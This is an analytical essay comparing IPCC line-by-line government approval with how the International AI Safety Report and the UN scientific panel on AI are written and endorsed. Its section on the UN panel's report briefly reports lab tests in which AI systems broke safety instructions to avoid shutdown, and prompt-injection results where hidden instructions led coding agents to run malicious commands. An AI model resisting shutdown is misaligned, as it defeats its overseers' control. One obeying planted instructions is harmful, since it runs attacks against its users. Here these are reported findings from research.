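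The European Union, the United States, Japan and other developed countries defended the figures as sound science. They had interests too, and Raman reports that some of them called the information the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations.

Sweden proposed a footnote to address the objections, and the Netherlands suggested new wording that kept the income groups. The developing countries rejected both. After delegates agreed to delete the material, the Netherlands and the authors tried to include a reference to the relevant parts of the full report, but the developing countries blocked that too. The summary lost four figures and the accompanying paragraphs.

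The complaint about the method was reasonable, but a footnote could have explained the problem to readers. The critics also refused to let the summary mention where to find the data, which suggests that they cared more about the coming negotiations than about the statistics.

The deleted material stayed in the Technical Summary and the chapters, and some of the report's authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. The official record of the session, IPCC (2014), lists 13 delegations that expressed reservations about the income groups in the full report, among them India, Saudi Arabia, the Bahamas and Venezuela. The full report kept the groups anyway, but a policymaker who read only the Summary for Policymakers would not have known they existed.

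On the last night, governments also cut almost 75% of the section on international cooperation. Stavins, the section's lead author, described this in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). A contact group had started work on the section at about 11 p.m. and had two hours to find acceptable text. Many of its members were climate negotiators, and the draft assessed research on the agreements they negotiated. Stavins blamed this conflict of interest rather than any particular country, and he stressed that governments had not changed the underlying chapters.

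The working group's three co-chairs responded in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They confirmed that governments had been unlikely to approve all the findings, but noted that the authors had agreed to the final text. The two accounts are compatible, since the authors could vouch for what was left even though a good deal was missing.

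Other edits in Berlin changed the meaning of a sentence about fossil fuel subsidies. The draft said that cutting them could reduce emissions "at negative social cost", meaning that society would be better off even before counting the benefit to the climate. After Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Qatar raised concerns, the sentence referred to subsidies in "various sectors" and no longer mentioned the cost.

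Some changes made the summary more informative. Malaysia pointed out that the draft praised the private sector's role in mitigation without mentioning that sector's emissions, and the final text covers both. Bolivia asked for clearer warnings about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the approved summary describes their availability and scale as uncertain.

### What approval buys and what it costs

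A government that has approved a finding line by line can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Mach, Freeman and colleagues argue in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) that approval gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the findings. Christopher Field, a co-author, had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so this is partly an insider's view.

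The carbon budget supports their argument. It is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. When governments met to approve the 2013 summary on the physical climate, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed its references to cumulative emissions, on which the budget is based. *Changing climate change* reports that the summary's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part to be approved, but it stayed in the summary with the agreement of the governments that had opposed it.

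Approving a summary does not oblige governments to act on it. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Bose and Raman (2018) noted in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* that the United States refused to endorse the findings. At the UN climate summit that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report. But none of the four had stopped the IPCC from publishing it, and delegates could still cite it at the summit.

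The most obvious drawback is how long approval takes. The 2023 session on the synthesis report ended 49 hours late, and IISD, a think tank whose reporters attend these meetings, recorded concerns about a lack of inclusivity. Overruns are hardest on small delegations, because a lone delegate can't attend several contact groups at once or negotiate through the night for long. Hughes counted 177 countries that had attended at least one of five sessions on synthesis reports, and 104 of them sent a single delegate on average.

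This leaves much of the bargaining to a few governments. In the sessions on the three main volumes of the sixth assessment, the EU and its member countries, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Small countries can still be heard if they invest in the process. Three Caribbean states made 6% of the interventions, often to support the IPCC's authors or the 1.5°C goal.

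Approval also tends to make the summaries longer. Mach and colleagues found that the text grew by 17% to 53% in recent assessments, except where governments failed to agree on sensitive passages. The 2022 summary on mitigation grew from 31 pages to 53. Some additions clarify the science, but others are qualifications that a delegation wants repeated wherever a certain term appears.

Social scientists disagree about how to interpret the approval process. Kari De Pryck treats approval sessions as a way of building consensus, and she observed countries coordinating there in the same blocs as at the UN climate talks. Hughes sees approval as part of a wider struggle over who has to cut emissions, and as a chance for developing countries to challenge reports written mostly by scientists from richer ones.

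The geographer Mike Hulme has questioned whether an assessment needs consensus to carry authority, since seeking consensus can hide disagreements the public ought to see. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue that the IPCC's scenarios made removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide look like a realistic policy before anyone had shown it would work on that scale. If so, a report can influence policy through the options it assesses, even when every sentence is neutral.

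### Does the IPCC understate risk?

Critics often say that the IPCC's conclusions must be timid because oil exporters can object to every sentence. There is decent evidence of this for the summaries. In 2022 Saudi Arabia repeatedly tried to insert the word "unabated", which would limit statements about cutting emissions to uncaptured emissions. The New Republic found little direct language about phasing out coal, oil and gas in that year's summary on mitigation, whereas the full report warned that emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure alone would exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C. A year later, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary of the synthesis report, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

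But governments do not always succeed in weakening a finding. In 2007 the draft summary said that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, which in IPCC terms means a probability of at least 90%. China and Saudi Arabia proposed a weaker phrase, but the final summary kept "very likely".

Scientists can also be too cautious on their own. The 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because the scientists thought the research was not yet good enough to quantify it, so abolishing line-by-line approval would not have changed the figure. The next assessment included an estimate of that acceleration and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres, though it also used different emissions scenarios.

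Other errors were overestimates. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the world has since warmed by about 0.2°C per decade. Much of the difference arose because some greenhouse gases increased less than it had assumed.

The charge is therefore much stronger against the summaries than against the full reports. It is strongest where the summaries cover fossil fuels and which countries should cut emissions, the subjects on which governments have the most at stake. A reader who suspects a summary is too mild can check it against the chapters of the full report.

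### The glacier error and the review of 2010

The IPCC's most famous mistake exaggerated a risk. A chapter of its 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret.

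Governments had accepted the chapter without discussing it line by line, and the claim was not in the summary they approved. Acceptance therefore guarantees little about any single sentence in a volume of nearly a thousand pages.

The error became news only weeks after the release of hacked emails between climate scientists, some of whom appeared to want to keep critics' work out of reports and journals. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how the two episodes deepened sceptics' distrust of the IPCC and prompted changes to its procedures.

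UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review (Bommasani, 2025). In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process a success overall but found that the people who wrote the glacier passage had not dealt adequately with reviewers' doubts. It called for stronger review editors, clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, a policy on conflicts of interest and an executive committee to respond quickly to problems. It also wanted governments to send written comments on a summary before the approval session.

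The IPCC adopted much of this. It set up an executive committee, wrote a conflict-of-interest policy and created a formal procedure for investigating and correcting possible errors. Its decisions in Kampala (IPCC, 2011) dealt with the quality of reviews and the approval sessions, among other things. The procedures now include the written round of government comments.

The reforms met more resistance when they affected governments' own role. By 2014 a group of outside advisers had told the IPCC that there was an "inherent conflict of interest" in having governments nominate the members of its bureau. The IPCC's own committee on conflicts of interest added that the IPCC's elected leaders should not take part in negotiations that use its findings. Some delegations in Berlin rejected the charge, arguing that governments had a right to choose their nominees and that developing countries had too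 few experts to fill the two roles with different people. The shortage of experts is a real difficulty for a small country, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

### The stalled seventh assessment

Governments can also influence a report by deciding when it appears. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment. Scientists are already drafting its reports.

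One group of countries wants all three volumes out in time for the second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the volumes on impacts and mitigation to come later. The Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables, set out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

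| Option | Physical climate | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Supporters of a later date argue that the faster schedules leave less than three years for work that began with the selection of authors in August 2025, and that scientists should not have to fit their work to a political event. They have a point about the pace. Even under the fastest options, only the volume on the physical climate would be ready when the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. But a delay until 2029 would leave ministers at the final summit without an up-to-date assessment of how to cut emissions, which would suit countries that export fossil fuels. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting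 without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) warned that governments might have to plan the next phase of climate action without consensus on matters such as how far some warming can be reversed.

The governments could not agree on a budget in Addis Ababa either, which left the IPCC in what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis". They reconvened online and settled the 2027 budget early on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had earlier said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision in 2026. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on the physical climate, called this "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult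 conditions.

The United States has historically been one of the IPCC's largest funders, but in February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in China. They included NASA's chief scientist, who co-chaired the working group on mitigation. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

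Under the IPCC's procedures, every member of the United Nations is a member, so the United States may still formally belong. American scientists can still write for the IPCC because observer organisations may nominate authors, as a group of American universities did in 2025. But if no American delegation attends the sessions on the seventh assessment, the United States will be unable to block or change a sentence, and a later administration could say that the country never agreed to the text.

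## How the International AI Safety Report is written and endorsed

The International AI Safety Report grew out of calls for an "IPCC for AI", but no government approves its wording. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say. Governments nominate advisers, whose advice he can reject.

### What the early proposals asked for

In July 2023 Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The paper proposed an intergovernmental commission, modelled on the IPCC, to help experts reach consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It also suggested a second organisation to set safety standards and possibly monitor whether countries followed them.

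In the *Financial Times* that October, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a panel of independent experts. Like the IPCC, it would do no research of its own.

Two weeks later, the Bletchley Park summit produced something more modest, a project with a chair and a deadline rather than a permanent body. Britain announced it as the "State of the Science Report" and soon renamed it, according to Electronic Specifier's *Expertise drives international AI safety report*. Under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the project was to issue two publications in 2024, and the secretariat was to look for ways to continue it.

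In August 2024, when only an interim version of the report existed, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues assessed the project in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They thought the project had achieved a great deal in a short time, but they proposed dividing the work between the United Nations, which would produce broad reports with its member states closely involved, and a separate body led by independent scientists, which would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. There are now two reports, much as they proposed.

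### Who controls the text

Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition in slightly more collective terms, saying that more than 30 writers jointly had full discretion over its content and that Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it.

Outside specialists read early drafts. A complete draft then went to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who "provided technical feedback only". The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer could insist on a change.

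Some of the panel's members are not technical people. The UK government's July 2025 list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel includes university researchers, civil servants, a Sony executive nominated by Japan and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. According to the list, members' second job is to promote the report's findings in their own countries.

Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he had kept the private sector out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited companies to submit evidence for the next version, because they drive most of the advances in AI and also publish research on its risks.

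| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Companies named as reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| Section for panel members' dissent | Yes, used by one member | No | No |
| Ministers' forewords | UK, South Korea | UK, France | UK, India |
| US government nominee on the panel | Yes | Yes | No |

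OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the second edition, but none of the writers worked for them. In contrast, at least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed it, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also had someone among the writers. Review by colleagues is a weaker check than review by strangers, though colleagues can still criticise each other's work.

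Bengio has the last word on the report and has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so the report could lean toward his views. But Sayash Kapoor was among the second edition's writers and Arvind Narayanan was among its senior advisers, and both are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. They have stayed involved through several editions, which is decent evidence that Bengio has not turned the report into a statement of his own position, though outsiders can't tell how often he overruled them.

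The disclaimer in the first full edition said that the report did not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. The second edition softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Bengio, the chair, is therefore formally responsible for a text that neither he nor anyone else has to agree with. This is normal for a review of other people's research, but it means that a reader can't cite the report as anyone's position.

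### How British is it?

The British government commissioned the report and still has a large part in producing it. The second edition names nine secretariat staff from the UK institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the text, which has a serial number from the British technology department, but the licence lets anyone reuse it.

The secretariat's administrative role can give it influence over the report. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the chair on which writers to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Civil servants therefore handle other governments' criticism. The UK institute also helped run a project that shaped its own testing priorities.

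None of this shows that Britain influenced a finding. Bengio wrote in both the interim report and the first full edition that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The government also labelled its download page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) "Independent report", and later withdrew the page because the report had moved to its own website.

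Ministers, usually from Britain and the country hosting the next AI summit, write the report's forewords. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called the report "an essential tool" without mentioning any particular finding. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, came closer to endorsing one when he wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature". He also listed "concentration of power" among the challenges the edition reviews, but it has no section on that subject. Forewords are a courtesy from the host, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a government's considered view of 200 pages of evidence.

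### Sources without peer review

The writers also use research that has not been through peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The 2024 rules allowed this from the start because the field moves so fast, and asked for "high-quality sources" instead.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists six signs of a good source: it makes an original contribution, engages with earlier research, deals with objections in good faith, describes its methods, admits their limits and has influenced other scientists. The writers use these signs to guide their judgement and don't score each source against them. Bommasani contrasts this with public health, where reviewers often grade evidence using a standard system called GRADE.

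The last sign is the most awkward to use, because a study published a month before the deadline has had little time to influence anyone, and a well-known study may owe some of its fame to the company that promoted it.

Waiting for peer review would cause a bigger problem, because much of the basic information about frontier models exists only in documents from their developers. The reference lists mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk. Of the 12 language models that the second edition gives as examples, 11 have a reference marked this way. The asterisk shows where a claim comes from, but readers still have to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own product.

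### What happens to disagreement

The report discusses disagreements among researchers in its main text. Under the 2024 rules, the writers had to state where experts agree and explain where and why they disagree.

When members of the advisory panel disagree, the chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus among them. If that fails, the chair decides. Members then see a nearly final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

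One of the 32 members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded objections in the interim report. He found its tone excessively negative and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever people did, which he thought could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

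His objections are useful because they are specific enough for a reader to check against the tone of the interim report. The two full editions have no section for differing views, although the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) overview page still said in July 2025 that members could have their dissent noted. Perhaps the later drafts satisfied everyone, or perhaps members with complaints saw little point in a footnote. Outsiders have no good way to find out, because the 2024 rules do not require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments.

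### Out of date before publication

The first full edition includes evidence collected up to 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach.

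Bengio added a signed note at the front of the report, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained new abilities since the experts finished writing. He could add the note within weeks because no government had to approve it.

In October 2025 the project began to publish Key Updates, shorter reports on important developments between the full editions. The Office of the Chair explained in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) that the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report.

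The first update covered what AI models could do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) attributed the year's progress mainly to training models to reason step by step and letting them use more computing power when they answer, rather than to building larger models. The second update, on managing risks and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

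The second full edition came out ten weeks later. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the models that completed the UK institute's attack simulations in the spring of 2026.

### The United States and the second edition

A US Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition, and the department still had a nominee on the July 2025 list. The second edition, which was published on 3 February 2026, lists no American nominee. TIME's newsletter *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials and the Business of Pharma* reported that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the second edition.

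Bengio confirmed that the United States would not sign the final version, and said it had commented on earlier drafts. He added that the more consensus there was around the world, the better. The Commerce Department gave no explanation.

The US administration was leaving many kinds of international bodies, including the IPCC, which is the simplest explanation for why it didn't endorse the report but can't be the full one. Ten days after the report came out, the US centre endorsed the international network's practices for testing AI. The administration was therefore willing to endorse a text on how to measure models, but not one on how dangerous they might be. This fits its wider dislike of talk about AI safety, though nobody has shown that it objected to any particular finding.

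The refusal had very little effect on the report's content. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities helped to write it, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. But the refusal weakened the report politically, because an American official who dislikes a finding no longer has to explain why the government's own nominee took part.

### "Backed by 30 countries"

The 2024 rules contain no step at which governments sign anything, so it is unclear what the United States refused to sign. It probably declined to have its name listed. People who describe the report often overstate the other governments' role.

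The TIME newsletter described the second edition as "cosigned" by 30 governments and international organisations, including China. Bommasani wrote that the first full edition had "the endorsement of 30 nations", which is surprising from someone who helped write it. The project claimed in press releases from October and November 2025 to be "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations".

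According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 32 nominators each named one person to the panel for the second edition: 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

By nominating an adviser, a government gets to see the draft early and has a chance to correct mistakes about its own country. But the nomination takes place before the text exists, so it can't amount to agreement with the text. China's nominee, for example, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his presence on the panel does not show whether the Chinese government accepts the report's conclusions about cyberattacks.

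The project seems to have noticed the difficulty. Its February 2026 press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), changed the claim to "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from" more than 30 countries and organisations. This wording is much better, although "advised by" would be better still.

Some descriptions make the opposite mistake. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* calls the first full edition a "U.K. government report". The U.K. government owns the text but did not decide what went into it.

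Australia, one of the participating governments, summarised the report's findings on a government web page without adopting them as its own. The page, *International AI safety report 2026* from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, named the country's panel member, linked to the report and described what "the report finds". It also concluded that developers and policymakers needed to manage risks appropriately, which goes slightly further than the report, as the report makes no policy recommendations.

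### Synthesis without consensus

Bommasani argues that the report should not try to produce a consensus. He separates generating and synthesising evidence from the further step of forming a consensus, in which experts in the field deliberate until they find out what they can agree on.

He considers the International Report the best synthesis available for AI policy and thinks it should remain a synthesis. Each edition already takes more than a hundred people many months. If consensus forms elsewhere, the report can relay it.

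He suggests NeurIPS for the job. It is the largest AI research conference and drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He proposes a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as which evaluations are trustworthy enough for a law to refer to. He would leave the question of whether governments should regulate AI to others.

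A conference has advantages over a group that one chair selects, because thousands of researchers could take part and a survey would show how many held each view. But NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have a stake in the answers. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. Those rules work tolerably well when a reviewer has to step aside from a friend's paper, but managing conflicts would be harder if a large share of the people voting worked for companies that the resulting law would cover.

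Synthesis and consensus are also harder to separate than Bommasani suggests, because the writers must decide that experts agree before they can report it. He cites one such case from the first full edition, which describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openly released models by the risk they add to what already exists. The writers inferred this consensus from their reading and their own discussions, without a vote or survey, and a different group might have judged the level of agreement differently.

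Some of those involved wanted more than a synthesis. The contributors to the first full edition hoped it would help the world "move towards greater consensus". In their foreword, the British and French ministers promised to keep up an effort to "drive global scientific consensus". The text of the International AI Safety Report was more careful, noting that a consensus on the risks of advanced AI was "still being forged" and that in many cases it therefore did not put forward confident views.

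Bommasani's distinction still applies when someone cites the report. A claim in the report is good evidence that a capable and varied group of researchers found it well supported after reading widely, but weaker evidence that most AI researchers would agree, because no one surveyed them.

### Would government approval help?

If governments approved a summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC, the claim that the report is "backed by 30 countries" would become true, and those countries would find it harder to dismiss the findings later. Officials would also have to read the text closely, which they don't have to do to nominate a professor. And a government that disagreed would have to object to particular sentences in front of the others, whereas the United States could leave in 2026 without giving a reason.

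One argument against requiring government approval is that it would be too slow. The first International Report was out of date within weeks, and its two Key Updates appeared 41 days apart. Diplomats from 30 countries could hardly have approved either update on that schedule.

Governments also have their own interests. The United States and China have the leading AI companies and would have reasons to soften a sentence, much as Saudi Arabia does in climate reports because of its oil. Softening would probably be easier than in climate science. When the evidence on a risk consists of a few laboratory studies, a delegate can ask to delete a finding as too uncertain, and the authors have less evidence to defend it with.

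*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises a workshop of specialists, records the same hesitation. Participants liked the idea of an IPCC-like body that would combine independently built models of AI risk, but they expected pressure from developers with commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. They thought the body would have to be shielded from that pressure while keeping participation broad enough for people to accept its findings, and that this was at least as much a political design problem as a technical one.

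Letting governments vote is one way to reduce the power of a single country. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested this for the UN's annual report. A council could amend the report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, and outvoted members could add a dissenting footnote. Scientists would publish shorter reports twice a year without waiting for the council.

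If the 32 governments and organisations that nominate the International Report's panel adopted this rule, an amendment would need 22 votes. No single country could delete a sentence, as one sometimes can at the IPCC. But 22 governments could rewrite a finding that the evidence supported, unless the authors could still refuse changes, as IPCC authors can in practice.

Requiring government approval would do the International Report more harm than good at present. The report's main strengths are speed and the freedom to describe weak evidence as weak. Approval would put both at risk in exchange for a commitment that the most important government might not make anyway. If approval had been required in February 2026, the United States could have disputed the text sentence by sentence or stayed away. If it had stayed away, the summary would have lacked US support, as the report does now.

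The argument could change if the evidence on some risks became much firmer. Governments might then approve a page or two of settled findings every few years, while the full report continued as before. The secretariat could make an easier improvement now by publishing the panel's comments on each draft with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with its reviewers' comments. Readers could then see what the United States asked for before it took its name off the report.

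## How the United Nations scientific panel on AI differs

Unlike the International Report, the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a seat. The Assembly wrote the panel's rules and appointed its members, but it has no say over the wording of the panel's reports.

### The rules in resolution 79/325

Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They worked out the details over the next year, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

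Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. He must give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments but doesn't have to choose them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The 19 women and 21 men on the final list come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

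Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not specify which interests are disqualifying or require the UN to publish the disclosures. It bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies, and some members come from the private sector. All 40 members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

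The panel must publish one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe what a policy would do but not tell governments to adopt it. It must also stay out of military matters. This limit became more explicit during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) attached the words "non-military domain" to the Compact, while the July draft applied them to the panel's activities. The panel has therefore left out autonomous weapons.

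### The vote of 12 February 2026

Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of proposed experts for the panel on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Eight days later the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and its associated dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic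 competition. The account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

The American objection is weak as a criticism of the panel because the panel can't regulate anything. It applies better to the dialogue, where governments are supposed to look for common ground on AI governance. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that the United States differed from its allies in Europe and Asia, which voted in favour along with Russia and China.

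Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the vote on its members because of the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject only that candidate. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

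### A report written in six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs it with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. The members describe no outside review of the draft and say that wider consultation with other experts will follow.

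An outside reviewer might have caught some slips in the executive summary of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The summary states that automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. In the body of the report, the tenfold increase is in the data the laboratories produce, which need not lead to ten times as many discoveries. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economics chapter that figure covers only the United States and the comparison is with 1940.

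The report has a chapter on each of seven domains.

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but worse in a later test |
| Economy | Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect |
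| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from AI models persuade people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work |

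The panel mainly warns that AI abilities are growing faster than the means to measure and control them. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It thinks the gap between abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel is more reserved about biological weapons. Its members write that AI is lowering the expertise these weapons require, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

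Some of the panel's numbers soon went out of date. The panel gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. In November, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74% using tools.

Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Her description implies more agreement than the report's disclaimer, under which no member has to endorse every point. But if she is right about the negotiations, the report is more likely to have left out an alarming claim than to have exaggerated one.

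In public, the co-chairs avoided recommending policy. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to test models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not their role. The report is less strict about this. It says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Many readers would take the first statement as a recommendation. The second is a little awkward from a panel the UN created, even if the idea is a good one.

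### Geneva, and the road to New York

The panel presented its findings on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Governments had no vote on the report there. The resolution provides for a presentation, discussions and a summary by the dialogue's two co-chairs.

*Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that the discussions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that countries could govern AI differently as long as shared standards and evidence connected their approaches. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group, said that people rarely discuss how many countries lack the capacity to oversee AI. The ITU mentions no government that disputed a finding, but it coordinated the event's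 preparations, so it had little reason to dwell on disagreements.

Many governments seem to care at least as much about who will have AI as about what it might do. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide and the concentration of power. In February, China had already urged the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a "core issue".

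About a month before Geneva, Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on threats such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. The panel covers both threats, so American officials could use its evidence without accepting its authority.

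The panel's first comprehensive report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then, it plans to consult more widely and publish short briefs on pressing subjects. Possible topics include child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work.

The New York meeting will be more like a negotiation than the Geneva meeting. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the panel continues under its present terms. This gives the panel's members a reason not to offend large groups of states, though nobody has shown that it has affected their work.

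### How Guterres has used the findings

Guterres is free to recommend policies, and he began doing so the day the report came out. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he argued that governments and ordinary people would lose influence over AI if it kept developing without common rules, and he urged governments to act immediately.

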